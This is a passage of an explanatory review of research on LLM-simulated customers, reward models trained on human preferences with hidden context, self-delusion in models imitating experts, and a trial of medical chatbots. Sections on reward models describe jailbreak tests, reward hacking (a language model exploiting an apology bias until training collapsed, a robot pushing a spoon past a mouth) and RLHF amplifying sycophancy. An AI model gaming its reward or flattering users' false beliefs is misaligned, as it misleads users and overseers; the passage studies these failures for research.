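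The experiment's design also affects the answers. In the GPT-4 experiments, widening the range of random prices made the demand curve flatter, even at prices that both ranges included. Gui and Toubia suggest that the model may associate a wide range with an unusual kind of shop. GPT-4o-mini was still sensitive to the range after they told it that they had chosen the prices arbitrarily. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview were less sensitive, which suggests that this weakness may fade as models improve.

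Some newer simulations supply more context without describing an experiment. In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026), GPT-5-mini plays a customer of the clothing chain H&M and, in response to a single prompt, gives its probability of buying at each price on a list. The list shows that only the price varies. The prompt also states what the customer usually pays, which fixes one of the variables that shifted in Gui and Toubia's experiment. Asking about several prices can also be risky, because when Gui and Toubia did so one price at a time in a single conversation with GPT-4, the demand curve depended on whether the prices were presented in rising or falling order.

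A blinded simulation doesn't always go wrong. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), the model plays a customer who has come to a shop to buy diapers, and the market share of Pampers mostly falls as its price rises, with small upticks at prices of 35 and 40. The model has less to guess because the customer already needs diapers and is choosing between brands. But the demand curve comes entirely from the model's choices, so it doesn't show whether real parents would respond the same way.

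### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Researchers can learn about real effects from simulations. Gui and Toubia cite an analysis of 70 American studies in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, although GPT-4 overestimated their size. It is hard to know when to trust a particular simulation, and researchers often check only whether the simulated answers resemble human ones.

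Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, show how misleading that check can be. They used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries that tested 11 ways of changing climate attitudes and behaviour. Three small models predicted each person's answers from a profile. Their average error was only 7% larger than that of simple regressions fitted to human data, but the models misjudged the treatment effects by about 9 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the regressions did.

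The prompt that gave the most realistic answers included examples from similar respondents, and it increased the error in the estimated effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For climate action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that told the models to reason from a psychological theory gave the best estimates of the effects, but didn't consistently make the answers more realistic.

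The errors in Gui and Toubia's table also measure the level of purchases, but a shop considering a price rise needs the slope, which is how much purchases change with price. Suppose the share of buyers falls in equal steps from 80% at a price of zero to 30% at twice the regular price. A simulation that predicts 55% at every price implies that price makes no difference, yet its mean error is 0.136, about the same as the best blinded result. A simulation that is 13.6 percentage points too high at every price has the same mean error but gets the slope exactly right.

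Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways of making simulations usable. The first, which includes unblinding and fine-tuning, aims to make simulated and human behaviour interchangeable. The second, statistical calibration, leaves the difference in place and uses some human data to correct for it, much like the doubly robust estimate in an earlier section. If a simulation predicts that a discount will raise purchases by 20 points, and a small experiment with people shows that it overstates such effects by 8 points, the corrected estimate is 12. Under explicit assumptions, calibration can give valid estimates that are more precise than those from an equally expensive experiment with people alone. But the 8-point correction is estimated from one set of products and customers, and it will be wrong for others if the simulation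 overstates their response by a different amount.

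## Reward models trained on preferences with missing context

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements. Someone reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any response, and developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model is given the prompt and the response, but usually not who made the choice or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call this missing information hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

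### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The chance that someone prefers y to another response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. If 60% of people choose A over B, the best-fitting lead for A is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

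A lead of 0.41 in reward score could mean that everyone finds the two responses almost equally good, or that people firmly disagree about which is better. The reward model gives each response only one score, so the scores don't show which is the case.

### Averaging over people who disagree

Suppose the annotators fall into two groups, which value the responses as follows.

| Group | Value of A | Value of B |
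|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 40% of annotators | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 |

If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of the choices and gets the higher score, even though B has a much higher average value. The choices don't show how strongly anyone feels. If the first group valued B at 0 and the second valued A at 0.9, the choices would be the same, but the averages would be 0.96 for A and 0.40 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average value from such choices, however many there are.

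The example depends on people choosing consistently even when they hardly care. If their choices were as random as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the first group would pick A only 52% of the time, while the second would pick B 73% of the time. Overall, people would pick B 58% of the time.

With more than two responses, the reward model doesn't simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks responses by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating the other responses:

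Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y beats y′)

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best-fitting scores rank responses in the order of their actual average win rates, assuming unlimited data and a model that can give every response any score. At the best fit, the average win rate that the scores predict for each response equals its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so a response with a higher score must also have a higher actual average win rate.

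Suppose the data also include C, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below it. A still beats each of the others 60% of the time, but B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so B now ranks first. Halpern and colleagues warn that such near-copies are common, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. So the ranking of A and B can change with the mix of responses in the training data, even if nobody's opinion changes.

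Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. It asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This helps the majority a little and badly hurts the students who need the money.

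Average value isn't obviously a better rule than Borda count. Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, while an average could let a small group with extreme preferences decide the ranking. But people can game Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the disagreement about every response follows the same pattern, the two rules produce the same ranking.

### Learning a range of scores

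Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a range of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and models a choice as

P(y beats y′) = Φ((μ − μ′) / √(s² + s′²))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. The other version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of a list of possible scores. In both, a wide range is meant to show that people disagree about a response, not that there is too little data.

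They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which goal applied to each choice.

The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate in the table is how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, for harmless prompts, the reward model gave the higher score to the response annotators found more helpful. The cautious versions score each response by the bottom 1% of its range instead of the mean.

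| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

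The cautious categorical model roughly halves the standard model's jailbreak rate but loses two points of helpfulness accuracy. The lower jailbreak rate comes from the caution, since both new models do worse than the standard model when judged by the mean. The experiment measures only how reward models score responses, not how a language model trained on those scores behaves.

The method seems to detect hidden context. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the mean-and-variance model was trained on helpfulness alone and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness alone, but only 53% when it was trained on both.

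Caution works well here because the contested responses are mostly harmful, but it would probably make the Pell Grant problem worse. A response that poorer students value highly and richer students dislike also has a wide range, so a cautious model would mark it down.

The predicted ranges also have no fixed scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities the same. This doesn't affect the cautious ranking, but the numbers can't be used to tell whether a response is good in absolute terms. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per response solve this, one for whether it exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 16% chance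 of exceeding the second, its mean must be 0.5 and its standard deviation about 0.5. They produced these labels with other reward models and with language models acting as judges, which may have hidden context too.

### When people judge the answers to their own questions

Unlike in the cases so far, the mix of judges often varies from prompt to prompt, because people judge the answers to questions they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical expertise, which is a confounder because experts ask more specialist questions than other users and also prefer answers with more jargon.

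Suppose experts choose the jargon-filled answer 80% of the time and other users choose it 20% of the time, and experts write 90% of the specialist questions. Jargon then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the comparisons on those questions. A reward model that scores jargon higher on them is right on average as long as the mix of users stays the same. But if a hospital gives the assistant to its patients, who ask specialist questions about their own illnesses, they will choose the jargon-filled answer only 20% of the time.

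To predict what people *would* choose if someone else decided which texts they saw, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar rely on three assumptions:

- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and those two responses.
- **Unconfoundedness.** Which texts people see is unrelated to what they would choose. Self-written prompts can easily violate this.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing in the data.

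If L(x; y, y′) is the choice a person would make when shown a given prompt and pair, and L is the recorded choice, these assumptions give

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | x, y, y′]

If the data record each person's expertise or objective, the last two assumptions need to hold only within each group. But each group must then have a chance of seeing every kind of text, including kinds its members would never ask for.

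No dataset contains every possible text, so in practice positivity has to apply to features of texts, such as tone or length, and those features must capture everything that affects people's judgements. Even a strong correlation between two features reduces accuracy, especially when the correlation changes. In one experiment, the correct choice depended on how truthful a response was and how well it followed instructions. When the two features were uncorrelated in training, accuracy was 69.3% on similar data and 64.5% on data where they were negatively correlated. When their training correlation was 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%.

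### Breaking the link between prompts and objectives

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested confounding on HH-RLHF. In the original data, people who judged helpfulness mostly saw ordinary requests, while those who judged harmlessness saw prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which response to a provocative prompt is more helpful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the type of prompt matched the judge's objective, from 100% of the training examples, as in the original data, down to 50%, where the two are unrelated.

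The comparison covers three reward models, all of which use the judge's objective. The Base model receives the objective as an additional input. Multihead turns the text into a shared representation, then uses a separate final part for each objective. Adversarial adds adversarial training, which Tan and colleagues tried on the hospital notes, to remove information about the objective from the representation. Because the objective is a proxy for prompt type, this is meant to remove information about prompt type too. The table shows accuracy in percent on test examples where prompt type and objective don't match. Guessing would score 50%.

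| Matching examples in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 60% | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| 70% | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

The Adversarial model performed best at every level from 50% to 90%. At 100%, all three models did little better than guessing, and Adversarial did worst. It still scored 68.4% on matching examples, so a test on data like the training data would not have revealed the problem.

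Changing the training data improved accuracy more than changing the model did. Replacing 3,000 of the 30,000 matching examples (10%) with mismatched ones raised Adversarial's accuracy from 53.5% to 58.9%. With that mix, Adversarial was only 3 points more accurate than Base. All the accuracies are modest, perhaps because the researchers trained small networks on fixed representations from Llama 3 8B instead of fine-tuning Llama itself.

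Adversarial training may work better here than it did for the hospital notes because the model receives the objective separately, so removing traces of the objective from the representation discards little information the model needs.

### How optimisation makes the errors larger

A reward model with these flaws does more damage once a language model trains against it. Developers usually limit how far the language model can move from its starting point, π_base. In the ideal case, the result is

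π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

where β sets the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the language model starts out giving A and B equally often. A's lead of 0.41, from winning 60% of the choices, multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 to the power of β. With β = 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, in line with the vote. With β = 5 this rises to 88%, and with β = 10 to 98%, so the 40% who strongly prefer B almost never get it.

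*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula to study sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. It proves that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the starting model's responses. Under weak optimisation, this means that responses with the trait score higher on average. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can outweigh the average, so sycophancy can spread even when the reward model usually prefers corrections.

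Optimisation also creates its own distribution shift. The reward model learned from responses that earlier models wrote, but the language model learns to write whatever scores highly, including kinds of response that were rare or absent in that data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this in simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon, and the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples. The reward model picked the better of two test examples 97.6% of the time. But it had learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was always better, so the trained robot tried to move it past the mouth and behind the head. This robot succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In another task, scratching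 an itch, the success rates were 1% and 97%.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar failure in a language model. The reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the language model exploited this until training collapsed. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the learned reward and the true one grows as optimisation gets stronger. The survey adds that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, degrades in a similar way.

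High accuracy on a standard test is weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise a language model against. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found no correlation between reward models' average accuracy on such tests and the quality of the language models trained with them.

### Corrections that use existing data

Several methods from 2026 try to remove a bias from preferences that developers have already collected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits a reward model's representation into factors that cause people's choices and factors that don't, such as length, and lets the score depend only on the first kind. It reports better results on mathematics and dialogue. But this approach looks less suited to confounding by user, because jargon does cause experts to choose an answer,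 so a method that keeps only causes would keep jargon.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) estimate how much each annotator favours a feature that the developer has specified in advance. They simulated annotators who tended to prefer responses signed with certain kinds of name. DPO increased a language model's use of the favoured kind from 50% of the time to 96%. Their method removed 81% to 95% of this shift. With real annotators who favoured long responses, it removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused.

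They also prove that annotators' choices alone cannot separate how much a feature such as length is really worth from the annotators' biases about it. Suppose one annotator seems to favour long responses by 0.5 points and another by 1.5. They would make the same choices if length were really worth 1 point and their biases were −0.5 and 0.5. The choices show only that the two differ by 1 point, so the developer has to decide how much length should count.

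Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, survey further options, including doubly robust methods and instrumental variables. An instrumental variable, such as a coin flip that decides which model answers, affects people's choices only by changing which responses they see. They suggest sensitivity analysis, the approach behind the bound in an earlier section, as a direction for research on preference data.

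### Collecting better preferences

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that developers should change how they collect preferences, because better models can't fully make up for combinations missing from the data. Their gold standard is to assign prompts and responses at random to a representative group of people, so that who judges a response doesn't depend on the prompt. This costs more than asking users about their own conversations, and some people will have to judge answers to questions they don't understand or would never ask.

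Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study how to compare language models when users choose which one to use. If programmers prefer one model and are also stricter judges, its ratings will make it look worse than it is. They prove that a small randomised experiment, combined with a simulator that reruns the models on stored prompts, is enough for a fair comparison. The large log of ordinary use then only makes the estimate more precise.

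Random assignment doesn't remove a bias that all the annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions might change what annotators prefer, but it has no data yet to show that this happens.

Another option is to record each user's objective, or infer it from demographics or past conversations. This means collecting more personal information, and in the HH-RLHF experiment, knowing the objective wasn't enough when each objective appeared with only one type of prompt. The finished system also needs the current user's objective to select the right score.

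Developers can also ask people why they chose a response. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), using simulated robots that had to pick the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task, so a reward model could rely on colour instead of size. Their method turns the stated reason, "the cube is larger", into a direction in the model's representation and trains the model so that differences along that direction account for the choice. When the colours were swapped on the picking task, accuracy was 54% for a standard reward model and 82% for the new method. The new method still reached 78% when only a quarter of the choices came with a reason.

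These reasons were computer-generated and always correct. People take longer to write reasons than to click on a response, and their reasons may be wrong. Someone who picks an answer because it sounds confident may say they picked it because it was more accurate.

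## Imitating experts who know more than the model sees

People usually know more than they write down. A mechanic may write "replaced the alternator" and leave out the test that showed it was faulty. A language model learns to predict what such writers will write next, but when people use it in the writers' place, it doesn't have the information the writers had. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that a model used this way can treat its own guesses as evidence, which the paper calls self-delusion.

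### A prize in one of two boxes

In their example, a prize is equally likely to be in the left or the right box, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The transcripts record which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Here u is the prize's location and a is the opened box.

A model trained on these transcripts learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model watches a new expert open the left box, it correctly predicts a prize.

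Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks left by chance. If it treats this choice as evidence, as it would an expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(u = left | a = left) = P(a = left | u = left) · P(u = left) / P(a = left) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1

The model is certain of a prize. But it would have been just as likely to pick left if the prize had been on the right, so its choice carries no information about u. Treating the choice as an intervention gives

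P(u = left | do(a = left)) = P(u = left) = ½

The two calculations differ only in who chooses the box. In the transcripts, the chooser knew where the prize was, but in use the model chooses without knowing. This is the kind of distribution shift described in the first section, because the outcome given a and u stays the same while p(u | a) drops from 1 to ½. The words "opened the left box" are identical in both cases, much like the ambiguous prompts given to simulated shoppers. More transcripts would not help, because the prize is in the opened box in all of them.

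With repeated choices, the delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert picks machine 3. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 3, which leaves them at twice what they were before the choice.

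In one run of 20 rounds, the model chose the same bad machine 19 times and won 5 times. In two of the three published runs of this kind, it chose a wrong machine in most rounds. When past choices counted as interventions, so that only the payouts were evidence, the model chose the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds in all three runs.

### From boxes to invented facts

Each word a language model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Suppose a user supplies the first and third words of a text, x₁ and x₃, and the model writes the second, x₂. If u is what a human author would have known, a model that learned from human text in effect uses

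P(u | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | u, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | u, x₁) · P(x₁ | u) · P(u)

Ortega and colleagues point out that the factor P(x₂ | u, x₁) should be left out, because the model wrote x₂ without knowing u.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Suppose the guess has a 20% chance of being right, but people who name a paper's author are right 95% of the time. The model then continues as if Maxwell were almost certainly the author, and may describe Maxwell's other work. If the prompt had included the paper's title page, the model wouldn't have had to guess. This delusion matters most when the text contains little evidence of what its writer would have known.

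A language model benefits from conditioning on its own words when u concerns only the imagined author. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small model on an artificial encyclopedia whose authors held one of two sets of beliefs, or both at once. The model's internal state after five statements predicted the author's type with 98% accuracy, and about two thirds of the articles it generated were consistent with a single set of beliefs. The first few statements in each generated article, chosen by chance, determined which type of author the model imitated. Conditioning on those statements keeps the article coherent but can't make its claims true.

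It is unclear how far self-delusion explains the way real models build on invented facts. Ortega and colleagues offered only an imagined conversation, in which a fast-food assistant keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer says the menu is tacos. Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to future work.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied a similar error in GPT-4 in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and gave 13 × 745 as a factorisation. Asked separately, it recognised that 13 is not a factor. Across three sets of 500 questions, it recognised 87% of the false claims it had used to justify wrong answers. This fits the theory that the model treats its own "no" as evidence that a factor has been found, since a person who says a number isn't prime has usually found one. But Zhang and colleagues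 attribute the false claims to the order in which GPT-4 wrote its response. It nearly always began with yes or no, before it could do the necessary calculation, and then had to write something consistent with that answer. Their experiment can't show whether the false claims came from a mistaken inference or a habit of consistency.

Self-delusion also doesn't explain why a model guesses in the first place. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Both accounts could be right, with theirs explaining the guess and self-delusion explaining what follows it.

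### Training with an expert present

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that uses two kinds of error signal. One, which they call factual teaching, applies to anything that comes from outside the model, such as the contents of a box or a user's reply. The model predicts what will happen, and its penalty is −log of the probability it gave to what did happen.

When the model makes its own choices, it gives a probability to each box and then opens one. The expert, who knows where the prize is, says which box they would have opened, and the penalty is −log of the probability that the model gave to that box. The game then continues from the box that the model opened. This is counterfactual teaching, because the error signal comes from a choice that nobody carried out. In the two-box game, the model finds a frog half the time, so it learns from the factual signal that its own choices succeed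 half the time. Ortega and colleagues prove that, with enough training and a flexible enough model, the predictions treat all past choices as interventions.

Stored transcripts can't replace the expert. If the expert in a transcript opened the right box and the model picks left, the transcript no longer shows what happens next. The developer could switch to a transcript that begins with the left box, but the prize is on the left in all of those. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a developer with only transcripts must add assumptions about the hidden variable, and they leave open how to do so.

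### Retraining on the model's own choices

Douglas and colleagues show that the model can do without an expert if it can see the results of its choices. Let π(a | u) be the expert's chance of choosing a when the hidden variable is u. A model trained on the expert's choices learns to predict an outcome y as

Q(y | a) = Σ_u P(y | a, u) · P(u) · π(a | u) / P(a)

Retraining on its own choices removes the last factor, because those choices don't depend on u:

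Q(y | a) = Σ_u P(y | a, u) · P(u)

The first formula gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in the left box after the model opens it, and the second gives ½. Nobody has to tell the model where the prize was, but the location has to be drawn afresh each time and the box has to actually be opened. Text alone is not enough, and Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's writing ends up in a web corpus, training on that corpus will only confirm the model's delusions.

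Douglas and colleagues tested this on a simulated padlock that opens when its 15 switches match a code. Ten positions of the code are always the same and five change from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so the model learned to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the switches. The KL divergence between the predicted and true chances of opening, which is zero for a perfect match, was 1.39. A model that is certain of success when the true chance is one in four would get the same score. The divergence fell to 0.18 after they retrained the model on its own games, labelled with whether the lock opened.

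The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Flipping each of the five unknown switches once tries just 6 of the 32 possible codes, or 19%, so the retrained model probably still did little more than that. It predicted failure more accurately but didn't search much longer. The expert recordings were still useful, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05% of games.

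The missing variable can also be the player's skill. In another of their examples, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter start with a heart and win, while an eighth play three diamonds, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then play two more. Each round of retraining on its own wins doubles its odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and 4:1. In a test on noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, with a draw counting as half a win.

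### What recordings of experiments can teach

Self-delusion arises because the expert's choices reveal something hidden from the model. If the expert starts out knowing no more than the model, then P(a | u) = P(a), and the two calculations for the boxes give the same answer. Suppose the expert in the transcripts doesn't know where the prize is, so they lift the lid of the left box, look inside, and then take the prize from the correct box. A model can learn to lift the lid too, and then use what it sees to choose a box.

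Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent only by having it imitate recordings of an expert. The task had five variables whose causal links changed in every episode. The expert set each variable in turn, watched what happened to the others, and then chose the setting that would most increase a target variable. Variable D never affected variable E in the recordings but was the strongest influence on E in the tests. The agent, which could run its own experiments during the tests, still earned close to the maximum reward. It matched the expert's choices better than simple rules such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value.

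The experiments also included Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In each episode of a game, either colour, shape or texture secretly determined which object to pick. After four examples covering two of these features, Chinchilla could experiment and identify the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Explanations also helped agents when the recordings were perfectly confounded, with the rewarded object having a unique colour, shape and texture all at once. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape once the features were separated.

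Lampinen and colleagues say this qualifies the claim that an agent generally can't learn to imitate an expert from demonstrations alone. The two results are compatible, because the claim concerns experts with private information, while the experts in Lampinen's experiments gather their information within the demonstrations. Language models learn from text by both kinds of expert. A scientific article or a debugging log describes the tests and their results, while an encyclopedia entry mostly gives the conclusion. The experiments involved a handful of variables, so they show that such learning is possible, but not how much of it happens in practice.

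### How much remains in current models

Developers now train most leading models by reinforcement learning on the models' own outputs, which resembles the retraining that Douglas and colleagues recommend. The resemblance is closest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. But if a grader has no information about who wrote the paper, it can't penalise the guess of "Maxwell" or anything the model infers from it.

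In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the two-box calculation on real models. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either shown or hidden. The model had drawn that answer from its own probabilities, so seeing it again gave no information about the city, but it raised the model's confidence. Across all conditions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, which self-delusion doesn't predict.

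Models also treat an error differently depending on who seems to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of writers correcting themselves reduced this gap by 76%, which suggests that a lack of such examples in training is part of the cause. The design can't fully separate the effect of authorship from that of position, because the model continues a reply in one case and starts a new one in the other. The gap also seems to matter less for natural errors. When Tsui showed models their own real mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11%.

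*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the most encouraging evidence about reinforcement learning. The researchers had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the models made on turn 100, even models with over 200 billion parameters. Predicting more mistakes would be sensible if a careless person had written the record. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models aim for correct answers rather than likely continuations, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers.

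The second reason looks important, because reasoning models make more mistakes after reading a wrong solution. In *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), models read a wrong draft, checked it and then solved the problem again. The problems came from four mathematics competitions and were hard enough that strong open models sometimes failed them. On average across the four competitions, one wrong draft reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 52% to 36% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 51% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 83%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 96% to 94%. Telling open models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect.

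Most of those drafts came from other models, so the drop isn't self-delusion in the strict sense. *Pigeonholing* (2026) likewise tested seven open models on multiple-choice science questions and found that over 75% of their wrong answers repeated an error that the user or the model had already made in the conversation. Any text in the context can mislead a model, including its own. None of these studies compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning while changing nothing else, so they can't show how much of the improvement in the strongest models comes from training on their own outputs.

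Real conversations give some idea of how often the problem occurs. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 continue 150 logged chats. An automated judge found that it relied too heavily on earlier replies in 14.3% of 729 turns. In 27 turns (about 4%), it repeated a false fact from an earlier reply. GPT-5.2 treated the earlier replies as its own, although they came from the original logs. When the researchers replaced them with unrelated text, it once apologised for writing "unrelated garbage text".

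The simplest remedy they tested was to show the model less of the earlier replies. Replacing each one with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text. But a summary can still pass on a false fact, and some requests, such as correcting a reference in the previous answer, depend on the exact words.

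## Medical assistants used by the public and what a test before release can show

Patients, like the experts in the previous section, know more than they write down. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may not mention that it started suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about such symptoms. People did no better with a chatbot than without one, even though the chatbots alone did much better on the same cases.

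### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten cases and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two cases each and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action and named the conditions they had considered.

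The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models. The table shows how often the models were right, in percent.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
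|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. If chatbot users named one in a third of cases, that odds ratio means the control group did so in about 47%.

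### Where the information got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when tested alone and in 69% of conversations with participants, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one.

The drop from 95% to 69% fits the idea of an omitted variable, though Bean and colleagues don't use the term. They read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

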